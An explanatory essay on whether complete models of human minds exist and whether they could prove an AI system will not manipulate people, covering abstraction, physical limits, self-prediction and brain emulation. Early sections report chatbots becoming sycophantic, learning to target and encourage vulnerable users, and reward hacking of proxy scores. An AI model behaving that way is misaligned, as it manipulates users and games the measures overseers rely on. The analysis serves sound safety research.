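# In-principle and practical completeness of models of the human mind

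## What it means to model a mind completely, and what a guarantee against manipulation claims

A model of a human mind is a description, usually a computer program, that can be used to predict how a person will respond to what they see, hear or read. Psychologists and economists build such models to explain behaviour, and companies build them to predict clicks, purchases and approval. Some models have two or three variables, while some proposals aim to simulate an entire brain. A brain is a finite physical object, so a description that leaves out nothing relevant to behaviour may well exist. But limited data and computing power restrict what people can build, and every model built so far leaves things out.

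The difference matters in practice when a machine searches for ways to change what a person does. For example, some developers train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which makes replies that earn a thumbs-up more likely. OpenAI reported that its April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal of this kind, and that the change may have helped make the system sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Other developers have tried to change beliefs directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a program, fitted to 56,283 conversations, that predicted at each turn how far a person's belief would move and was then used to make a chatbot more persuasive.

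The developers of such a system might try to prove that it will not manipulate anyone by modeling the person, using the model to predict the effects of each possible reply, and forbidding any that would manipulate the person. Whether this can work depends on how three claims are related.

### Three claims

For a given person at a given moment, H(r | x) is the probability that the person gives response r to input x, where x includes everything that reaches them: the words, the timing, the pictures, and the conversation so far. A model M assigns its own probability, M(r | x). From here on, a complete model is one for which M(r | x) = H(r | x) for every response and every input the person could receive.

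The existence claim is that some model matches the person on every input:

∃M ∀x ∀r: M(r | x) = H(r | x)

The exploitable-loss claim concerns tractable models, those small enough for someone to build from obtainable data and to run or search with available computing power. Call the set of them T. Every one of them merges inputs to which the person responds differently, and an optimizer (a process that searches for the actions scoring highest on some objective) can use the difference:

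∀M ∈ T ∃x, x′: M(· | x) = M(· | x′), yet H(· | x) ≠ H(· | x′), and an optimizer can find and profit from the difference

The manipulation guarantee is about actions. If A is the set of actions open to the system, then no action in A manipulates the person:

∀a ∈ A: not Man(a)

A weaker version allows a small risk, and says that the probability of manipulation stays below a stated bound δ.

The existence claim and the exploitable-loss claim can both be true, in which case the complete model lies outside T. A table of perfect play for chess exists in the same sense, although nobody has written it out.

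The guarantee is stated without reference to a model. One might prove it with a complete model, with a rough model whose errors are all on the safe side, or by making the set A so small that the proof needs little psychology. For example, if the system can only state a museum's opening hours, the proof needs hardly any theory of the visitor. So the exploitable-loss claim, if true, rules out one way of proving the guarantee but leaves others. A complete model would also not be enough for a proof. Fifty words drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand make 10^200 possible messages, and no one could check them one at a time, even if getting each answer from the model took no computation. The proof would also need a definition of Man(a).

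### A model with one feature too few

Suppose a fundraising system writes to one person, whose agreement depends on three binary features of the message: whether it comes in a friend's name or an organisation's, whether it asks for money or a signature, and whether it says help is needed today. The model keeps the sender and the request but drops urgency. Half the messages in the data are urgent.

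| Message | True rate, not urgent | True rate, urgent | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation asks for money | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Organisation asks for a signature | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Friend asks for a signature | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Friend asks for money | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A description that treats different inputs as the same is an abstraction. In the top three rows, the abstraction is exact because the urgency it leaves out makes no difference. In the bottom row, the model merges a message that succeeds with probability 0.1 and one that succeeds with probability 0.9, and predicts 0.5 for both. This prediction matches the average success rate over many such messages but is off by 0.4 for each one.

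Suppose an optimizer chooses messages to maximize the chance that the person agrees. If it can consult only the model, it will choose the friend's request for money, which has the highest predicted chance of success, and it will have no basis for preferring the urgent version. If it can also observe how similar people actually respond, it will need very little data to tell which version works better. One trial of each version ranks the two correctly with probability 0.81 and wrongly with probability 0.01; otherwise they tie. The optimizer will soon settle on the message that succeeds with probability 0.9, while the model still predicts 0.5.

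Average-case accuracy is how well a model predicts on inputs drawn from ordinary use. Worst-case accuracy is how well it predicts on the inputs where it errs most, including inputs that an optimizer has picked. One can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose only one in a hundred of the friend's requests for money had been urgent. The model would then predict 0.108 for that row. Its average error there would fall from 0.4 to about 0.016, making it a much better model by the usual tests, but its worst error would rise from 0.4 to 0.79.

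In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe something close to this. They trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up ratings in therapy-style conversations. Some of the simulated users had a background that marked them as gullible or over-dependent, and they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging whatever harmful thing they wanted to do. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with the rest. This would barely change a score averaged over all users. Because the users were themselves language models, the experiment shows what an optimizer can find but tells us little about how many real people are vulnerable to the same manipulation.

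Economists use "completeness" for an average-case measure, and the word invites confusion. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a theory's prediction error with the error of a naive rule and with the lowest error that any rule could reach from the same features:

completeness (their sense) = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

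By this measure, a standard theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, and the best model used for how people imitate random sequences was 24% complete. The score depends on the chosen features and on the data. The fundraising model is 100% complete if the feature list contains only sender and request, because it predicts every average correctly. If urgency is added to the list, the same model drops to 38%, assuming that all eight messages are equally common, that error is measured as squared error, and that the baseline is a naive rule that always predicts the overall mean. Neither figure identifies the bottom row in particular as a problem. The measure helps economists decide where to look for improvement. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that once a model is near the best score for its features, only new variables will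 help.

### Losing detail, losing what matters, and being found out

The exploitable-loss claim in the bottom row of the table needs separate support for three points: that the model loses detail, that the lost detail matters to the property in question, and that an optimizer can exploit the loss.

Loss of detail is the easiest to establish. A model that compresses each input to k bits can distinguish at most 2^k inputs, so if the person has more than 2^k different responses, the model must merge some of them.

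Whether the loss matters depends on the question. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) proves that if a simplified decision problem merges only situations in which each action's value differs by at most some ε, the best plan for the simplified problem has a bounded error in the original. A small model can therefore be adequate, provided it merges situations that are similar in the quantity being studied. For example, two messages may win agreement equally often, one by informing the person and the other by deceiving them. A model that merges these messages can still predict agreement, but it can't be used to tell whether the person was manipulated.

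The literature disagrees on whether optimizers will find the gaps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Its "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" begins with the fact that training compresses complicated human aims into a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same. Search pressure then drives the system into these blind spots, which the paper calls an inevitable consequence of optimizing through an information bottleneck. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) builds on the hypothesis but rejects the inevitability, because a score can leave out a great deal and still rank everything correctly. For example, if a score overstates the true value of every output by the same constant, picking the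 highest-scoring output does no harm however hard one searches.

Wahi is right about this, since one counterexample refutes "inevitable". The remaining question is one of degree, and the answer depends on the search. Wahi notes that when a system draws several candidate replies and keeps the one with the highest score, its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the exploit turns up and how many replies the system draws. If the exploit turns up once in ten thousand replies, a hundred draws will contain it about 1% of the time and ten thousand draws about 63% of the time, even though the person and the model are the same in both cases. Passing a test under light search is therefore rather weak evidence that a system would pass it under heavy search.

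### Reporting a range instead of a number

A sound model can leave things out without being wrong, because it gives a range of responses that always contains the real one. For example, a sound model that ignores urgency would put the probability that a person agrees to a friend's request for money between 0.1 and 0.9. We can prove from this range that the probability is at most 0.95, but not the false claim that it is at most 0.6.

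Now suppose the developers forbid urgent messages. No message then succeeds more than 0.4 of the time, so "at most 0.6" is true. But the model has no record of urgency, so it still gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9 and cannot prove that claim. Logicians call a method sound if it proves only truths and complete if it proves every truth that its language can express. In this sense the model is sound but incomplete, and because it ignores urgency, nobody can use it to certify the system, even though the system is safe.

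Engineers already work this way with machines. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey of models that replace exact probabilities with sets of possible ones, describes using probability intervals to account for the error introduced by merging states. Some of the methods it covers return "true", "false" or "don't know". *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) explains that guarantees proved on an abstraction carry over to the original system when the abstraction captures all the behaviour of interest. Formal verification relies on this. With a person, the hard part is finding a range narrow enough to prove anything. The range from 0 to 1 is always sound but rules nothing out, and setting an upper limit of 0.9 requires knowing that nothing the model ignores can push the probability of agreement higher.

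### What the system stands to gain

Some of this work may be avoidable. Incentive analysis uses a system's objective and its causal surroundings to work out which things the system would gain by influencing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may gain by shifting opinions; a more emotional user, for instance, might be easier to predict. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. The analysis uses a causal diagram, which requires knowing what affects what but not the probabilities H. Without those probabilities, it cannot distinguish a strong incentive from a weak one. The paper calls its test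 "sound and complete", meaning that the test flags a variable exactly when some system with that diagram could have the incentive, not that it uses a complete model of the user.

### What counts as manipulation

The guarantee so far leaves Man(a) undefined. Broadly, manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, but the details are disputed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the proposed definitions by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

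A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues find that such an incentive is neither sufficient for manipulation, since the system may never discover which behaviour would raise its reward, nor necessary, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating its training text. Their definition of intent requires only that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. There is no agreed test for intent, but if the definition of manipulation leaves it out, a harmful fluke during early exploration counts as manipulation.

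Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, because they consider a person who is aware to have been persuaded if they assent and coerced if they don't. This conflicts with ordinary usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) points out that people commonly call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation, though these are hard for the target to miss.

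Harm has to be measured against a baseline, and choosing one requires a value judgement. People's opinions change even without a recommender, often for the better, so a change is not in itself a harm. Some apparent manipulation also helps its target. According to the encyclopedia, few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms.

Philosophers have tried to identify what all forms of manipulation have in common. Some define it as bypassing reason, others as trickery or as pressure short of coercion, and Robert Noggle proposes that it works by inducing mistakes. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen argue that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions exists. If they are right, a guarantee against manipulation has no precise meaning until someone stipulates a definition. That imprecision may be tolerable, since the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate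 definition is enough for law.

People who test AI systems define manipulation in different ways. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots, defines it as strategic and covert and does not require harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm in the process, which occurs whenever a system tries to bypass someone's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

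The choice affects what one has to prove. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues counted the manipulative cues that Google's Gemini 3 Pro used and measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of the change. A proof that a system seldom uses manipulative tactics would therefore not bound its effect on people, nor would a bound on the effect rule out frequent use of those tactics.

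A perfect predictor of responses would not settle which influences are manipulative either. In the earlier example, the friend's urgent request might say that the friend is stranded abroad and needs money tonight. A person who agrees is acting on a good reason if this is true, but has been deceived if the system made it up. Everything that reaches the person is the same in both cases, so H gives 0.9 for both, and a complete model has to do the same. The response probabilities alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. An emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal dynamics as well as its outputs, might reveal whether a message worked through deliberation or bypassed it, but it would still contain no information about whether the friend is really stranded.

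## The argument that a finite brain has a complete model

A short argument from physics supports the existence claim, that some model gives the same response probabilities as the person for every input:

1. A brain has a limited mass and fits inside a limited space.
2. A physical system of limited energy and size has only finitely many states that a measurement could tell apart.
3. Given the brain's state and the next input, the laws of nature fix the probability of each next state and each response.
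4. A finite table could therefore list all these probabilities, and that table would be a complete model of the person.

Turing (1950) gave a simple example of such a table. A wheel makes a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions.

| Position now | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
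| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

These few entries cover everything the wheel can do. If the lever slips one time in ten, the entries in its column become probabilities, 0.9 for staying put and 0.1 for moving on. For a brain, each entry would be p(s′, r | s, x), the probability that a brain in state s moves to state s′ and produces response r when it receives input x. Multiplying the entries along each possible path through the states and adding the products gives the probability of any sequence of responses to any sequence of inputs.

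The third step is an assumption about nature, and someone who believes that a non-physical soul steers the brain will reject it. Turing, who thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, admitted that telepathy would cast doubt on this kind of assumption. Most other critics accept the assumption and object to other parts of the argument.

### Counting the states

The second step rests on a limit that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. Bekenstein (2005), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, states it as

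S ≤ 2πER/ħc

where S is the system's entropy, E its total energy including the energy of its mass, R the radius of a sphere that encloses it, ħ the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. Entropy here is the natural logarithm of the number of distinguishable states, so dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. Substituting E = mc² gives at most 2πcmR/(ħ ln 2) bits. For a brain of 1.5 kg inside a sphere of radius 6.7 cm, this comes to

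2π × (3.00 × 10^8) × 1.5 × 0.067 / (1.05 × 10^−34 × 0.693) ≈ 2.6 × 10^42 bits

which is the figure that people usually give for the human brain. It allows up to 10^(7.8 × 10^41) states. For comparison, Turing put the computer then working at Manchester at about 10^50,000 states.

Bekenstein derived the limit by imagining dropping an object into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view, while the black hole's entropy grows by an amount that depends on the energy it absorbs. If the object had more entropy than the limit allows, total entropy would fall, violating a version of the second law of thermodynamics that includes black holes. Physicists have disputed the details of this derivation, but Bekenstein writes that nobody now disputes the limit for complete, isolated objects with weak gravity.

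The argument needs only a finite number of bits, and other methods give very different numbers. Under the holographic bound, which depends on a system's surface area, the same sphere can hold at most about 8 × 10^67 bits. The thermodynamic entropy of 1.5 kg of water at room temperature is only about 6 × 10^26 bits. Most of those bits describe the jostling of molecules, which probably has little effect on what a person says. Turing reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits and favoured the lower end.

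A quantum system with finitely many distinguishable states can also be in any of a continuous range of superpositions of them. If these superpositions matter to behaviour, the table has to list the numbers that govern how they change, instead of having one row per state, but there are still finitely many such numbers. Probabilities are also real numbers, and a finite table can store only finitely many digits of each. Strictly, then, a finite table can approximate the person as closely as one likes, but may not match them exactly. If each row is off by at most η in total, predictions T steps ahead are off by at most Tη. A day contains 86.4 million milliseconds, so with one-millisecond steps, rows accurate to one part in 10^14 would keep the error over a day below one in a million.

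Such a table would be useless in practice. The number of its rows would have about 7.8 × 10^41 digits. Nobody could fill it in by experiment, because a person who answered one question every second for eighty years would supply only 2.5 billion observations, and each question would leave the brain in a slightly different state. A program that stored a single brain state and calculated its changes from the laws of physics would be far smaller than the table, but someone would have to measure the state first. The argument still establishes that a feature of a mind is not impossible to model just because it belongs to a mind.

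### Could a mind be uncomputable?

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computer program can reproduce human mathematical understanding. He started from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Penrose held that, for any system mathematicians know to be sound, they can see that some of these statements are true, so they cannot themselves be following such a system. He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no program can calculate.

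Even if Penrose is right that the brain follows an uncomputable physical law, that would not show that a complete model of a person is impossible. A function is uncomputable when no single program gets all of its infinitely many cases right. A function with finitely many cases is always computable, because a program can contain the list of answers. A person lives for a limited time and can take in only a limited range of inputs, so the list of that person's response probabilities, rounded to any chosen number of digits, is finite. An uncomputable law would make the complete model harder to find, because nobody could calculate the list's entries from the law.

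Other critics dispute the step from Gödel's theorem to the mind. Turing had already answered an earlier form of the argument. He accepted that the theorem shows each particular machine has limits, but replied that people who use it against machines assert without proof that the human intellect has none. Outdoing one machine is also not the same as outdoing all machines at once, since a cleverer machine may answer the question that defeated the first. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to Penrose's argument that a program that captured human mathematical ability might be too complicated for any human to understand. In that case, mathematicians could not see that the program was sound, which Penrose's argument requires them to do.

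### Noise, chaos and hidden states

A person asked the same question twice may give different answers. The definition of a complete model requires it only to give the same probabilities for those answers, not to predict which one the person will give. Turing used this idea to answer the objection that the nervous system is continuous and a digital computer is not. His example was a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine that gives slightly different answers each time. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer when asked for π, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities such as 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. It would then be very hard for a questioner to tell the two machines apart.

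Small disturbances in a brain do spread. In 2010, Michael London and colleagues reported that one extra spike (a single electrical pulse) in a neuron in rat cortex led to about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* describes a more recent experiment in which researchers used light to add spikes to single, identified neurons in awake mice. The extra spikes quickly set off widespread activity in the surrounding network, and the researchers could tell from that activity which neuron they had stimulated.

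When a system amplifies small differences, measuring its starting state more precisely extends a forecast only slightly. If differences doubled every ten milliseconds, for example, a measurement a million times more precise would extend an exact forecast by only a fifth of a second. This sensitivity limits what an observer can predict, but it does not remove any rows from the table.

It is harder to say how much of the brain's variability is truly random. In *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, fully deterministic model neurons produce spike trains that look like independent random events. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* notes that single cortical neurons respond very reliably to direct stimulation in a dish, and attributes most of the variability in living animals to the activity of the surrounding network. In *Low-noise encoding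 of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) tracked exactly when a mouse's whiskers touched an object, and found that neural responses varied less than random firing would, often as little as is theoretically possible. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, finds no convincing evidence that quantum chance affects how neurons behave.

The meaning of the probability H(r | x) depends on whether the model uses the brain's true state or only what an observer can measure. Suppose the brain is deterministic, and that half of the states consistent with everything an observer can measure lead the person to agree to a request, while the other half lead to a refusal. Given the true state, the probability of agreement is 1 or 0, but the observer can do no better than 0.5. The fundraising model that left out urgency had the same problem, except that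 here the missing feature is inside the person's head. The argument from finiteness supports a model that uses the true state, while any model that someone could fit to data averages over many states. An optimizer that happens to find a clue to the hidden state, such as how fast the person is typing, can exploit the difference between the two models.

### Where the system ends

A brain is not isolated. Blood brings it sugar and hormones, the gut and the heart send it signals, and everything the person sees and hears changes it. But Bekenstein's limit applies to complete systems, and he shows how leaving parts out can give a wrong result. The physicist Don Page had proposed a counterexample in which a metal sphere, divided into many thin shells, holds a single particle of light. Adding shells increases the number of places the light could be without increasing its energy, so the entropy seems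 to exceed the limit. Bekenstein replied that the metal walls have mass. Once the calculation includes their energy, the whole system stays well within the limit.

The same limit applies to the whole body. A 70 kg person inside a sphere of radius 0.9 m contains at most about 1.6 × 10^45 bits, roughly 600 times the figure for the brain alone. Including the surroundings is less practical. Light from 26 billion kilometres away can reach a person within a day, so an unconditional forecast of tomorrow's behaviour would need the state of everything within that distance. Bekenstein also warns that the limit may fail for large pieces of the universe, because they are not complete systems.

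A complete model avoids most of this because it is conditional. It gives the person's response to each input x without predicting which input will arrive. Since x includes everything that reaches the person, the list of inputs is longer. The same message may work differently before and after lunch, so a system that controls only the message has to allow for how hungry or full the person might be.

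### Telling people what they will do

Suppose a machine has the whole table and announces to a stubborn person that they will turn left. The person turns right. If the machine had announced right, the person would have turned left, so neither announcement could have come true.

A person who does the opposite of whatever prediction they hear does not refute the complete model, because the table already contains both cases. In one row the person hears "left" and turns right, and in another the person hears "right" and turns left. Both rows are correct, but no announcement of which way the person will turn remains true after the person has heard it.

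The same point holds for probabilities. Let f(p) be the probability that the person donates after hearing that they will donate with probability p. A public forecast is correct only if f(p) = p. For someone who mildly resists predictions, f(p) might be 0.9 − 0.4p, which makes a forecast of about 0.64 correct. When f is continuous, a correct forecast always exists, and the economist Herbert Simon used this to argue that pollsters can publish correct election forecasts. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, replied that f may be discontinuous. If some supporters abandon a candidate as soon as a poll shows the candidate winning, there may be no correct percentage for the pollster to publish.

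Scriven also thought that a single person could falsify any statistical forecast. If told that they will choose from one half of the options r% of the time, the person can choose from that half (100 − r)% of the time instead. This fails when r is 50, because the forecast then comes true. To falsify every forecast, the person needs a discontinuous rule, such as always choosing from that half when the forecast is 50% or less and never choosing from it when the forecast is higher.

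Karl Popper began the modern debate about predictability in 1950, and Rummens and Cuypers credit him with separating metaphysical determinism from scientific predictability. The two differ because the past might determine the future even if nothing inside the universe could predict it. According to Takács, Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's theorem.

Donald MacKay, in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), considered prediction from the standpoint of the person deciding. A scientist might correctly predict someone's choice from the state of their brain. But believing the prediction would change that state, so the prediction would no longer rest on an accurate description of it. The scientist could adjust the prediction so that it would be correct if the person believed it. Its accuracy would then depend on that belief, so the person would not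 be mistaken to disbelieve it. MacKay concluded that the person is not bound to accept any prediction of the choice until they have made up their mind. His conclusion is compatible with an observer having a complete model.

### Working out a secret prediction

Scriven argued that keeping the prediction secret does not always solve the problem. He imagined a person who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option they choose. The person has all the predictor's information and can work out what follows from it before choosing. If the information implied a particular choice, the person would find this out and choose something else. So the information either implies nothing about the choice or contains a falsehood.

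Scriven took this to show that determinism does not guarantee predictability even in principle. The choice still has causes, and an observer may be able to explain it exactly afterwards. Takács concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself. That follows only if scientific determinism includes the claim that some predictor inside the world could always work out what will happen. A complete table does not depend on such a predictor.

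Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the predictor can do enough calculation to allow for everything the person will calculate, and that the person can also do enough to repeat the predictor's calculation. It may be impossible for both to finish. Suppose each must run through the whole of the other's calculation and add at least one step. If the predictor has P steps available and the person has A, then P must be at least A + 1 and A must be at least P + 1, which cannot both be true. Whoever has too little computing power fails, but would have succeeded with more.

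They conclude that for every predictor there may be some person who can escape it, but this does not mean that any one person can escape every predictor. They also consider a person who can postpone the choice and keep calculating for as long as necessary. If the predictor is also allowed to do this, neither ever stops unless the hidden premise is true.

I find no comparable obstacle to predicting ordinary people in secret.

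 An ordinary person facing a large machine cannot repeat its calculation, so Scriven's condition fails and the machine's unspoken prediction may well be right.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a more general limit that does not depend on computing power. He describes an inference device by two functions of the whole history of the universe, one giving how the device is set up and the other giving its yes-or-no answer. A device infers a quantity if, for every possible value, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. No device can infer its own answer, because some setup would have to make it correctly answer "Will your answer be no?", and both yes and no are wrong answers to that question.

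Wolpert's first theorem extends this to two devices that people can set up independently of each other. Suppose each could infer the other's answer. Someone could then set up the first so that its answer always matches the second's, and the second so that its answer is always the opposite of the first's. The two answers would then have to be both the same and different, which is impossible. The result holds whatever the laws of physics are, and even for machines more powerful than any ordinary computer.

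Wolpert's theorem does not refute the claim that a complete model exists, since Wolpert also proves that for any quantity, some possible device infers it. The theorem concerns guaranteed answers, so on its own it does not rule out two devices predicting each other correctly most of the time.

### When the predictor talks to the person

Unlike a silent observer, a chatbot that models its user must count its own messages among the inputs. It can still compare possible next messages without circularity, because a complete model gives the probabilities of the person's responses to each one, and the chatbot can look at all of them before choosing. To plan several turns ahead, it must also predict its own later messages. It can do this by working backwards, finding the best last message for every situation that could arise, then the best message before that, and so on. The number of cases grows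 exponentially with the number of turns. Wolpert cites Bellman's equations, the mathematics of this method, against the claim that a prediction cannot allow for the effect of someone's learning it.

A system's actions can also reveal its predictions. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a bad record. The driver can tell, without being told, that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully. Similarly, a user who gets a sudden discount can infer that the company expects them to cancel. A model fitted to people who did not suspect a prediction may therefore fail on people who do.

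Announcing a forecast can make it true. Suppose a person donates with probability 0.1 after hearing any forecast below one half, and with probability 0.9 after hearing any other forecast. Both "10%" and "90%" are then correct forecasts. They are equally accurate, so a system rewarded for both accuracy and donations will announce 90%. Its forecasts will be perfectly accurate even though announcing them changes what the person does. Accurate prediction is therefore no evidence that a system hasn't influenced the people it predicts.

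Wolpert also defines a stronger kind of inference, in which one device can force any setup on another and still correctly infer the answer. He proves that no two devices can do this to each other. This suggests that if a system could choose a person's inputs and always correctly predict the yes-or-no answer that would follow, the person could not do the same to the system.

### Two early warnings

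In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann discussed how people recognise shapes. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Von Neumann accepted the result but doubted that the description would always be simpler than the network. People recognise triangles that are crooked, partly hidden or badly drawn, and triangles are only one of countless things they recognise. He suggested that the simplest description of this ability might be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

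Von Neumann raised the possibility that the brain's behaviour has no description simpler than the brain itself. If that is true of the behaviour that matters for manipulation, every model much smaller than the brain will get some of it wrong. Fink considers a similar idea, that no calculation could reach a person's decision faster than the brain does, and thinks it unlikely except in unusual cases. There is also some reason to expect a shorter description. The human genome contains only about six billion bits, and Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would need little mechanism, and then educating it. But to produce the mind of a particular adult this way, one would also have to reproduce that person's experiences, and nobody has a full record of those.

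Even a very short description can be impossible to find from a system's behaviour alone. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its response to an untried number, and he considered a thousand years a reasonable time for such a task. At one number every two seconds, a thousand years allows about 16 billion trials, which would cover fewer than two in every million of the possible numbers.

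Turing wanted to show that failing to find laws of human behaviour does not prove that there are none. His example also suggests that a complete model may be hard to learn from behaviour alone, although people are much more regular than a program written to be unpredictable. Copying the program's 1,000 units of storage would have been a far quicker way to get a complete model of it.

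## Brain emulation in the worm, the fly and the human

Some neuroscientists hope to copy a brain much as one could copy Turing's program, by measuring its parts and wiring and running a model of them on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress towards this in five species. It follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in distinguishing simulations from emulations. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens inside it. An emulation does this by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

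Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it will probably fail in situations unlike those in the diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to specify its writer's brain. Someone who writes 500 words a day for fifty years produces about nine million words. At ten bits a word, that is one bit for every 1.8 million synapses (connections between neurons) in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

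Either a simulation or an emulation could be a complete model if it were right for every input. An emulation with badly measured synapses would not qualify. The argument for emulation is practical, because a model that works in the same way as the brain is more likely to be right about inputs that nobody has tried.

Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. The model has to get far enough along each of seven scales.

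| Property | Pure simulation | Full emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or invented | A complete, verified map |
| Coverage | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Many, perhaps including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity (how connections change) | None | Connections grow and disappear |
| Individual neurons | Simple artificial units | Several electrical compartments each |
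| Neuromodulation (chemicals that adjust how circuits work) | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Time steps | None, or very coarse | Microseconds or less |

A model can meet the standard and still be inaccurate. Researchers measure accuracy separately, by comparing the model's predictions with observations of the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models of all five species on ten dimensions, and no model scored highly on all ten.

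### How far down the detail has to go

Plans for brain emulation leave out atomic detail. They depend on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that below some level, further detail makes no difference to behaviour. The air pressure in a tyre, for example, depends on the number of molecules and their average energy, not on the path of any one molecule.

For a brain, the assumption can be put in terms of the table of transition probabilities p(s′, r | s, x). Let g(s) be a coarser description of the state s, such as the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse. Scale separation holds exactly at that level if, whenever g(s₁) = g(s₂),

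Σ p(s′, r | s₁, x) = Σ p(s′, r | s₂, x)

for every input x, every response r and every coarse description z, where each sum runs over the states s′ with g(s′) = z. In other words, two brains that look the same at the coarse level have the same chances of doing each thing next and of ending up in each coarse state. The coarse description is then an exact abstraction, and a model built on it can be complete.

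Molecular noise doesn't necessarily break this condition, because the coarse model can include its effects as probabilities. The condition fails when the model leaves out something that persists and affects what happens later, such as a hormone that stays in the blood for hours. During that time, two brains that look the same at the coarse level can respond differently.

Scale separation would make the complete model far smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse neuron and its connections needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At the same rate, 86 billion human neurons would need 1 to 2 × 10^16 bits, whereas Bekenstein's limit for the brain is 2.6 × 10^42 bits. We don't yet know whether neurons and synapses are the right level to model, and the question is easiest to study in the smallest nervous systems.

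### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand through printed microscope images. The map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Forty years later, no model yet reproduces everything the worm does.

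One reason is that the map does not give the strength of the connections or the electrical properties of the cells. Researchers can measure these by attaching a fine electrode to a neuron, but only in a few cells at most at a time, and only in a worm they have immobilised and cut open. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to fill many of the gaps with values from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl but cannot yet follow a chemical trail or learn.

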